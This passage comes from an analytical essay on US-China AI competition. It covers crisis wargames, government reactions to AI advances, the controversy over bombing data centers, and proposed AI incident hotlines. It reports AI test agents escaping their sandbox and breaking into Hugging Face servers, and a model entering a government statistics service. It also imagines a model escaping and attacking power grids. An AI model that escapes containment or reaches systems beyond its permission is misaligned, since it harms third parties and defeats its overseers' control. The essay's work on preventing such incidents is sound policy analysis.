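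A game designed as an experiment gives better evidence about causes. The political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players, varying whether a team had a cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command systems and whether its own systems were vulnerable to one. Overconfidence in their own cyber weapon encouraged teams to target the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. This was a greater danger than fear of being vulnerable, which did not push teams to use nuclear weapons first.

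The game was about nuclear command, not AI programs. But if the result carries over, a government that has just obtained a powerful AI system for cyber operations might be more dangerous than the frightened government watching it. This would support Burdette and Demelash's view of which state is more likely to attack.

### How a scenario can build in its result

The designers of an exercise decide much of what a real government would have to find out. In Two Moonshots, intelligence agencies report what the Chinese Communist Party has decided, and in Cyber Surprise the Chinese advantage is a premise of the scenario. Players can doubt the details, but they know that RAND built the two-hour exercise around a real threat. A real government would first have to determine whether the threat existed, and in the earlier example of an AI alarm, about five out of six alarms were false.

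The menu of options has a similar effect. If the players' staff papers list disrupting a rival's model as an option, some groups will choose it, and fewer might have thought of it on their own. A game about the causes of preventive cyberattack, like Breakwater, has to make such an attack possible, and players can usually guess what a game is about. The two-hour limit also matters, because it gives players enough time to choose a policy but not to send an envoy to Beijing and wait for an answer. Governments used that kind of diplomacy in most of the nuclear crises that ended without an attack.

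Designers can also choose what each side wants. In one version of a tabletop exercise on AI, a competent American president who was deeply worried about AI led an international agreement to pause it for as long as possible. In another, the worried and competent government was China's, which regarded both American dominance and human extinction as unacceptable. The first version might well produce more diplomacy. Comparing such versions is a good use of a game because it shows how much the outcome depends on the designers' assumptions, which a single run can't show.

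Girven writes that the goal of RAND's exercises is preparedness rather than prediction. Designers therefore have a legitimate reason to build a crisis into the scenario, since participants couldn't practice responding without one. But it would be a mistake to treat such an exercise as a forecast.

### What the players' choices are evidence of

Exercises are good at showing which options capable people consider first and what they wish they knew. RAND's players wanted an independent way to check technical claims, and this need kept coming up as they tried to make other decisions. That finding does not depend on how many groups recommended an attack, and a government can act on it even if no crisis resembles the scenario.

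Crisis exercises are very poor at showing how often an attack would happen. Six groups played Two Moonshots. Even if none of six groups recommends an attack, up to 39 percent of all such groups might, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario about rogue AI agents, for which the same limit would be 53 percent. Hundreds more runs would narrow the range for people playing that scenario in a conference room, but not for presidents in a real crisis.

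The evidence about China is weaker still. Americans or Europeans designed most of these exercises, and the Chinese side is often a script or Western specialists giving their best guess. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes an exercise about a 2027 crisis over Taiwan in which members of Congress played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. It may copy past Chinese hacking quite well, but it had no record of China deciding whether to attack an American AI program, because China has never had to make that decision. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson 2026) simulates a border crisis between two nuclear powers, with language models playing all the leaders. Simulations of this kind test how AI would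 behave as an adviser or commander. Root's mathematical games have no human players.

Players in an exercise face no real consequences for their mistakes, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. They may be bolder than real leaders because no one will die, or calmer because they have not gone three days without sleep and will not lose an election if they look weak.

Even a broadly accurate war game may not change what leaders do. In September 1964, the Joint Chiefs of Staff held Sigma II, a game in which bombing North Vietnam failed to break its will to fight. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, was a player, but the following February he recommended a sustained bombing campaign, which began within weeks.

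## What governments have done with warning signs since 2025

Since January 2025, the US and Chinese governments have had several chances to react to a sudden advance in the other country's AI. Unlike players in an exercise, they faced real consequences. As far as anyone knows, they responded with bans, trade restrictions, accusations and talks, and neither deliberately damaged the other's AI program.

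### DeepSeek and the chip controls

When DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025, Donald Trump said it was a wake-up call for American industry. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek's models, and several US states banned them from government devices. These measures protected American data but did not slow the Chinese company.

Export controls could have slowed China's AI development. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* points out that DeepSeek had trained its model on chips from the American company Nvidia, so its success gave Washington a reason to tighten the rules. In April 2025 the US government began to require a license for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It relented in July, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip. Lohn (2026) told a commission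 that advises Congress on China that the government had loosened its controls.

A government that expected China to gain permanent dominance would hardly have sold it better chips within a year. American leaders may have seen the competition as mainly commercial, or concluded that R1 came close to the best American models but did not overtake them. Lohn warns against assuming that China shares the American fixation on having the most advanced model. Chinese companies have taken the lead in open models, which anyone can download and run, and this brings them customers and influence even if the best models remain American.

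Beijing responded to the chip controls by trying to depend less on American technology. It told data center operators in China to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, according to Perry World House. It also advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States, the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025. Both steps make the Chinese program harder to damage, much as AGI Rideout would for the American one.

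### Mythos and the fear of cyberattack

Anthropic's Mythos models gave Beijing a more immediate reason to worry than R1 had given Washington. R1 was a cheap, capable chatbot, whereas Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, an ability a government could use immediately. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems. Chinese officials had no access and had to consider that American intelligence agencies might get it.

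The clearest response since then has been diplomatic. After Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in May 2026, their governments prepared a formal dialogue on AI safety whose topics included AI-directed cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited by the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026). They held the dialogue in New York on September 20 and agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. In CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, an analyst cites Mythos as a reason to put the release of new models on the agenda.

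Mythos was probably not the only reason for the talks, because other incidents had made the same danger obvious. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reports in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) that in July, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had ordered the break-in, but if the servers had belonged to a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could easily have mistaken it for American sabotage.

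The US government did little to reassure anyone who feared its lead in AI. In May, Trump called off a new executive order on AI hours before the expected ceremony, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead," according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). In Powell's model, a rising state can sometimes prevent an attack by slowing its own rise, but Trump was unwilling to risk even a small delay.

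### The accusations of copying

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) stresses that this requires no break-in, because the copier can learn from a publicly released model. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that Chinese progress came from self-reliance, and told Washington to stop making groundless accusations. The two governments still met in New York less than two weeks later, though the US trade representative said chip controls were not on the agenda.

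If the accusation is true, it should reduce American fears of a rival suddenly taking the lead, because a laboratory that learns from its rival's answers can follow closely but will find it hard to jump ahead that way. But it also means that an American lead will not last long, and Burdette and Demelash expect the side whose lead is shrinking to be the more tempted to attack.

Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies stop distillation and the evasion of export controls, they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It warns that this opportunity will not last. The company proposes only peaceful measures and supports talking to Chinese experts about safety. But a Chinese planner who believed the forecast would expect a large shift in power within two years, and waiting looks most dangerous when such a shift is near.

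The known responses can be sorted by severity, from mildest to most severe:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Talks** | AI dialogue, September 2026 | The same dialogue |
| **Accusations** | Six Chinese companies accused of copying | Denial and protest |
| **Self-protection** | Bans on DeepSeek on government devices | A quota for Chinese chips, travel advice for researchers |
| **Economic pressure** | Chip controls, tightened and then loosened | Limits on rare-earth exports, more over trade than AI |
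| **Sabotage or attack** | None known | None known |

### How a proposed exercise became a call to bomb

The most alarming public discussion of an attack came from a think tank, CNAS, which published *Superpowers and AGI* on August 27, 2026. Its author, Jacob Stokes, had worked on national security in the Obama White House. One of the paper's nine recommendations is an exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. Another is to open diplomatic channels with China about AI. On September 3, Stokes said at an online event that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

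The South China Morning Post reported this under a headline saying the United States was "urged to consider" military strikes. The wording became stronger as the story spread. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, kept the word "consider." *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, dropped it. A week later, the German headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) said that the United States should bomb the data centers, and TechRadar ran *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026).

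The headlines had some basis, but some editors turned Stokes's request that officials study an attack into advice to launch one. He wants the government to assess measures ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes, including strikes before China has AGI. Wilkins quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions," and that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But he also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. None of his nine recommendations is to carry out a strike.

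Studying an attack can make one more likely, because a government that has already chosen its targets can act faster and with less debate. But a study can also discourage officials if it shows how large the attack would have to be, as the 1963 plan against China's nuclear facilities did. A realistic exercise on attacking Chinese data centers might discourage them too, particularly if the players had to decide what to do after China retaliated.

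### What Beijing could infer

Chinese commentators noticed the report at once. The military page of the portal 中华网 carried a Guancha article, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*, whose headline quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung calling the idea utterly reckless. The article conceded that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but complained that such talk poisons the atmosphere. In 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a Shanghai AI researcher took the proposal as a sign of American anxiety. WinFuture reports that state media compared attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism.

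Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, went further. 蕃新聞 reports that he advised China to treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and to retaliate against American bases, data centers and targets on American soil. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. Hu said he was trying to deter a war, and like Stokes he was speaking for himself.

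Chinese intelligence analysts can read the original report rather than rely on headlines. They could not reasonably conclude from it that Washington had decided anything, because American think tanks write about possible wars all the time. Suppose that Beijing had put the chance that Washington was seriously planning such strikes at 2 percent, and that a report like this one was twice as likely to appear if Washington was planning them. Beijing should then raise its estimate to about 4 percent.

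They could reasonably draw the more modest conclusion that some people with government experience regard strikes on Chinese data centers as a legitimate subject for planning. Hu made this point about Stokes's career. A cautious Chinese government might then disperse its data centers or hide more of its work. American analysts looking for signs of a breakthrough could easily misread either precaution, as in Jervis's security dilemma.

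Stokes admits that for decades the US government has not been organized to steal technological secrets. This might reassure Beijing that Washington could not find the right targets, but it also means that an American decision to strike might rest on poor intelligence.

The controversy did not stop the talks in New York. Beijing apparently thought it had more to gain from them than from protesting one report, and it probably did not see the report as American policy.

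### The Chinese cargo ship

On September 18, two days before those talks, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report prepared with the help of AI. The incident took place in the Middle East in the spring, during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce a report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. 虎嗅网 adds that aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and had the operation called off.

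CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry claimed not to know about the incident. It is also unclear how much the model contributed to the error. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification of the cargo to the analyst, while 虎嗅网 blames a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as true. Both could be right if the analyst accepted the model's answer without checking it.

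In this case an AI error contributed to a crisis. The Americans were reacting to a warning sign about nuclear weapons, not to Chinese AI. The incident is therefore not evidence that fear of a rival's AI leads to attack, but it shows that a mistake made with AI can pass through most of a military chain of command before anyone catches it.

Biddle's claim that the incident could have led to human extinction depends on a long series of further mistakes. A less frightening precedent is from 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but there was no war. A forcible boarding would have been more dangerous, especially if the crew had resisted, but the Americans would have quickly found out that they were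 wrong. A false report about an AI program would be harder to disprove, because there might be no cargo to inspect.

The part of the military that made the error was not especially reckless. Manila Bulletin reported in May that officials at Special Operations Command described AI as a way to give troops more time to focus, while a Pentagon official emphasized faster strikes. The error involving the ship required no deception, but the command's leader, Admiral Frank Bradley, warned in August that hostile users of AI were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

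Reuters reported the planned dialogue almost two weeks before CNN's story about the scare, which weakens 虎嗅网's suggestion that the scare led to the new channel for AI incidents. 虎嗅网 bases that suggestion on the agreement coming only eight days after CNN's story. The incident may still have influenced American officials who knew about it, though neither government has said so.

### The attacks on data centers in the Gulf

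In March 2026, early in its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon's data centers. Amazon said that drones had hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Banks and payment companies in the region lost some of their services.

Fars, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, justified the attack in Bahrain by claiming that such data centers support the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon sells cloud services to the US military, but this does not show that the damaged buildings were used for military work. The stated motive was unrelated to stopping an AI program.

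The attacks remove one reason to doubt that a state would bomb a data center, that nobody had done it. But Iran was already under heavy bombardment, so hitting Amazon's data centers added little to the punishment it could expect. If the United States or China bombed the other's data centers in peacetime, it would be starting a conflict with a nuclear power. The Gulf attacks are a better guide to what might happen if the two were already fighting over Taiwan. Either might then hit data centers for military reasons and also welcome the delay to its rival's AI program.

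A program's data centers may also be in another country. Perry World House reports that ByteDance and Alibaba train models on American chips in third countries. A strike there would avoid Chinese territory and might seem less likely to lead to nuclear war, but it would also be an attack on a country with no part in the dispute, as happened to the Emirates and Bahrain.

### What the lack of known attacks proves

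No strike on an AI program is known, which is good evidence that none has happened, since a government could hardly bomb a large data center unnoticed. It is weaker evidence about the future. If R1, Mythos and the evidence of copying count as three comparable warning signs that led to no strike, the true share of such signs that lead to a strike could still be as high as 63 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

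The three cases were also weak tests of whether a state would attack. The Chinese models were still slightly behind the American ones. Mythos was a serious threat to computer networks, but it did not by itself give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. Burdette and Demelash would expect restraint in all three cases, and so would supporters of MAIM, since none amounted to a bid for dominance. The record therefore does little to settle the disagreement between them.

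Silence is much weaker evidence against sabotage. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that one of the two governments had sabotaged the other's AI program since 2025. Suppose also that such an operation would stay secret 80 percent of the time. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate only to about 8 percent. A victim that recognized the damage as sabotage might also keep quiet, to avoid looking weak or having to retaliate.

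Some reported attacks are also hard to interpret. In late January 2025, as its R1 model was attracting worldwide attention, DeepSeek limited new registrations, citing large-scale malicious attacks on its services. Chinese state media reported that attack traffic had come from American addresses, but attackers often work through other people's computers, so the addresses are weak evidence of who they were. Nobody has shown that a government was responsible, and disrupting a chatbot would not stop its owner from training the next model.

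Stuxnet is a reason to wait before concluding that no sabotage has occurred. The security company Symantec later traced a version of the worm to November 2007, but nobody publicly identified it until June 2010, more than two and a half years later. A sabotage campaign that began when R1 appeared would not yet have been running that long.

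## Hotlines and incident notification

If a training run fails at a Chinese laboratory, its engineers may not know whether the cause was a software bug or sabotage by an American agency. Their government could investigate for weeks, retaliate on suspicion, or call Washington and ask. A hotline is a direct link that two governments set up in advance so that such a call gets through quickly and the recipient knows it is genuine. Washington and Moscow opened the best-known one in 1963. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set one up for AI incidents.

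### What a call can and cannot change

A hotline helps most when a government is about to act on a mistake. In the earlier example of 100 AI programs, 23 set off an alarm and 19 of those alarms were false. A call is easy to make, and some of the 19 rivals wrongly flagged could clear themselves by pointing to something the caller can check, such as contracts for a new cloud service. The other four would have strong reason to tell a similar story. If all 23 simply denied everything, the chance that any one alarm was right would still be about 17 percent.

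If a state's alarm is justified, a truthful answer from its rival over a hotline confirms its fear. The rival's leader can promise not to abuse a decisive strategic advantage, but a promise made over a hotline is no more binding than one made in a speech. Because hotlines leave this commitment problem unsolved, they can ease the fear of imminent attack much more than the fear of permanent domination.

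Some Chinese officers object to crisis channels for another reason, comparing them to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. They worry that the United States may send more spy planes close to China if it can always explain itself afterward. This worry is reasonable for deliberate actions but applies less to accidents, which governments have their own reasons to avoid.

### The Moscow–Washington link

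During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev's first settlement offer took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. Before President Kennedy had answered it, a second, tougher message arrived, demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, sent his cables by Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba, he had his reply read out on Radio Moscow because that was faster.

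The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on a direct communications link in June 1963, and it opened that August. Thomas Schelling was among those who had suggested one. The link used teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular legend. Each side wrote in its own language, and exchanging written messages gave leaders time to think and translators time to be accurate.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first used in a crisis on June 5, 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbors. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that morning, and the two sides exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson used the hotline to explain that the American aircraft flying toward the area were only going to investigate. Without that message,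 Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

Two days later Kosygin used the same link to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel kept advancing into Syria. Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. A ceasefire took hold that day, but the hotline had only helped the two leaders confront each other more quickly and clearly.

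### Notice of particular events

Later agreements specified when governments should call. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They also had to report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if either could create such a risk. A state that lost control of a weapon had to try to make it harmless. Much of this text would suit an agreement about an AI model that escapes its developer if "AI model" replaced "nuclear weapon."

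In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. Their warships had been shadowing each other closely, occasionally colliding, and aiming weapons at each other in mock attacks. The agreement banned the mock attacks, required ships to signal their intentions, and had naval officers from both sides meet every year to review incidents. Serious incidents became less common. The agreement did not limit either fleet, which probably made it easier to accept. The annual reviews continued through most of the tense years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

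The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, handle routine messages without involving leaders. According to Security Magazine's *US, Russia Sign Pact to Foster Cyber Security Communication*, they were meant to let each side warn the other of missile tests that could look like attacks. A 1988 agreement required each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, including where the missile would start and land. A false notice would be pointless because the other side's satellites and radar would detect the launch anyway. Russia kept sending these notices after it suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023.

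In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centers for cybersecurity incidents as well. The White House said either side could make formal inquiries about incidents of national concern through staff already on duty around the clock in both capitals. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia denied any role both before and after the warning. The message got through and made the American position clear, but neither side could use the link to establish who was responsible.

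### Messages that did not arrive

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, as it had promised, but the notice got lost in the Russian bureaucracy and never reached the radar crews. The crews saw something that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike. Within minutes the crews could tell that the rocket would land far from Russia. Analysts disagree about how close Yeltsin came to a decision.

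American calls to Beijing have gone unanswered in a crisis. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island. The two presidents had had a direct line since 1998, but for hours Chinese officials did not take calls from the US ambassador. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

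In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The two defense ministries had had a telephone line since 2008, so Beijing could have taken the call, but it refused in protest. Its defense ministry later explained that the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. In 2001, by contrast, Chinese leaders may not have settled on a position, and an official who answers before they do takes a personal risk.

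### What made channels work

The more successful channels dealt with narrow, recognizable events, such as missile launches and near-collisions. These are easy to define, so a duty officer can report one without first asking a minister whether it counts. The channels were also in constant use. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The American risk reduction center has developed such a habit. It began with a single link to Moscow and now exchanges messages with over 50 countries, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The South Korea-Japan-United States Trilateral Hotline*.

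A channel also needs to reach people who can act on a message. In October 2015, when American and Russian aircraft were both bombing targets in Syria, the two defense ministries agreed on safety rules. The Washington Times (2015) reported that they also agreed on lines that officers would staff day and night. The officers at either end could redirect aircraft, which an ambassador could not have done in time. Norway's notice, by contrast, went to officials who had nothing to do with radar.

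None of this helps if a government prefers not to answer. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren are hopeful about the American record with China. They find that the two countries can sustain talks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them. Their main example is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. It dates from 1998 and still operates. But China suspended the talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. They did not resume until 2024, so the forum was unavailable during the balloon crisis.

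China set a more encouraging precedent in September 2024, when it notified the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, although no treaty required it to.

### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

The AI channel grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, where he and Xi Jinping agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compares what the two governments published afterward. Both used the phrase "strategic stability," but Washington presented a set of deals and Beijing presented a doctrine. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity." Although such ambiguity may suit a summit, it hinders a warning system because its officials need to know what to report.

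Each side also suspected or admitted other motives for the talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This gave Chinese officials who read it a reason to say less. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators in China thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race.

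On September 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Bessent afterward announced an American proposal for a "notification mechanism" covering AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted relations between the two leading AI powers to become more transparent. China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues.

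China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trade officials meet often, which helps make talking a habit. But if a model attacked a power grid, the people able to assess and stop the attack would be at cyber agencies and AI companies, not at the US Treasury.

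### What the two governments agreed

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House published its account of the agreement late on September 25, and China published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both passages, which are each only three sentences long:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
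| **Status of the talks** | "established" | "agree on the establishment of" |
| **Purpose** | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **The channel** | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

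In both texts, the two sides have agreed to establish the channel but have not yet done so. The most visible difference is the name. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI in general, but the Chinese text does not use it. If both governments mean the same technology, the difference hardly matters. But under the usual meaning of "superintelligence," no incident with a present-day model would qualify.

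Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, set a limit for the American side, writing that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. A duty to report incidents need not go that far, since the 1988 U.S.-Soviet agreement to give notice of missile launches did not restrict either country's arsenal.

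According to the Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two militaries will also conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible." Progress has been slow. The two defense chiefs had already agreed in November 2025 to set up military channels (Indo-Pacific Defense Forum, *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'*, 2025). An earlier effort on cybercrime is also discouraging. Geller, in *U.S. and China establish cyber working group with Cold War-esque 'hotline'*, called the 2015 announcement historic, but the talks lapsed within a few years.

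### The November meetings

Bessent said more about the American plan in a speech on November 10. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he wanted each government to be able to warn the other quickly of serious incidents. He also expected the dialogue to cover pre-release checks on advanced models and human oversight of them. China's public summary did not include those topics.

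A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on which incidents the governments would report, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical event for an attack. It also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks cooperation might begin with sharing non-sensitive technical information.

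Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that both agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports plans for an action plan on strategic stability.

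The promise about human involvement covers what a government does on purpose, which is a different danger from the one the incident channel addresses. A rival cannot easily check whether a person approved an operation. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained open.

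By early December neither government had announced that the channel was working or published a threshold for using it. They also had not said whether the exchange planned for November took place separately from the leaders' meeting. Some of the details may exist in private. There are good reasons to keep a telephone number secret, but a secret threshold is harder to justify because AI companies would have to know it to report incidents in time. The leaders are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

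### If a model escaped

OpenAI's models have already caused two incidents of the kind the channel is meant for. In July 2026, its test agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face. A month earlier, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Neither incident caused an international crisis, but the networks involved did not belong to a rival state.

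Suppose an American company's model breaks out of a test, copies itself to rented servers in several countries, and begins to attack Chinese power companies. The first message to Beijing would have to explain that a model outside its developer's control is carrying out the attack and that no American official ordered it. The message should state when the attack began, which networks the model is known to have reached, and how Chinese engineers can recognize its activity. It should also describe what the United States is doing to stop the model, name a technical contact, and give a time for the next message. It should say what is still unknown, because a confident first account that later proves wrong will look like a lie.

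Sending this message quickly would be difficult. The company first has to notice the escape and tell the government, and its lawyers may want to wait. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Officials then have to decide that the incident is serious enough to justify sending the message. If Chinese engineers discover the attack before the American message arrives, it will be too late to serve as a warning and will look like an excuse.

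Beijing would have good reasons to doubt even a prompt message. An attacker would also claim an accident, which might delay retaliation, and power companies are a likely target in a real war. A useful explanation would reveal how capable the escaped model was, which might alarm Chinese analysts more than the damage. If Washington offered software to remove the model, Chinese engineers would suspect a second intrusion. Washington might also doubt a similar message from Beijing, since Bessent, according to AsiaOne, has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that they are being used in cyberattacks.

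What the message contains could matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose that Beijing first thinks it equally likely that the attack is deliberate or accidental. It then considers how often an innocent government and an attacker would send each kind of message:

| What Beijing receives | If accidental | If deliberate | Chance the attack is deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A bare denial** | 90% | 60% | 40% |
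| **Details that help to stop the attack** | 60% | 5% | 8% |
| **No such details** | 40% | 95% | 70% |

A denial alone does little to reduce Beijing's suspicion, because an attacker could easily send one too. Details that let the victim stop the attack are much more convincing, because an attacker would ruin its own operation by providing them. But in this example an innocent government can supply them only 60 percent of the time. When it can't, perhaps because the company does not yet understand what happened, Beijing becomes more suspicious. If the two governments agree on a duty to report, one that stays silent will look guilty, so they would be wise to require only what a laboratory can deliver within hours.

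Washington could also invite China to shut down any copy of the model it finds. A government that disowns an attacker lets the victim hit back without hitting the government itself, as a case from Syria suggests. In February 2018 a force that included Russian mercenaries attacked a position held by American troops and their allies. American officers called the Russian command, which said the attackers were not its people. American aircraft then destroyed the force, and the two governments avoided a wider fight. The invitation would work for copies on Chinese servers. Copies in the United States or a third country would be harder to deal with, because China could reach them only by breaking into somebody else's computers.

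An escaped model or a third country might forge a message from the other government, a danger with no good Cold War equivalent. The Moscow–Washington hotline encrypted messages with single-use keys, so a message that decoded properly was almost certainly authentic. A channel for AI incidents needs at least that much protection, and it should not depend on networks that the model could be attacking.

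### The Manchester Compact

An escaped model would also harm countries other than the United States and China. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact," according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover disclosure of risks and incidents as well as human oversight, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

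The best precedent for the part on disclosure came from the Chernobyl nuclear accident. After the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to report any nuclear accident whose radiation might affect another country. The Soviet Union joined, having just suffered serious harm from its own silence. Whether the harm could cross a border would be a sensible test for AI too. It avoids any argument about whether a model is "superintelligent," and it would have covered the break-in to the Australian service.

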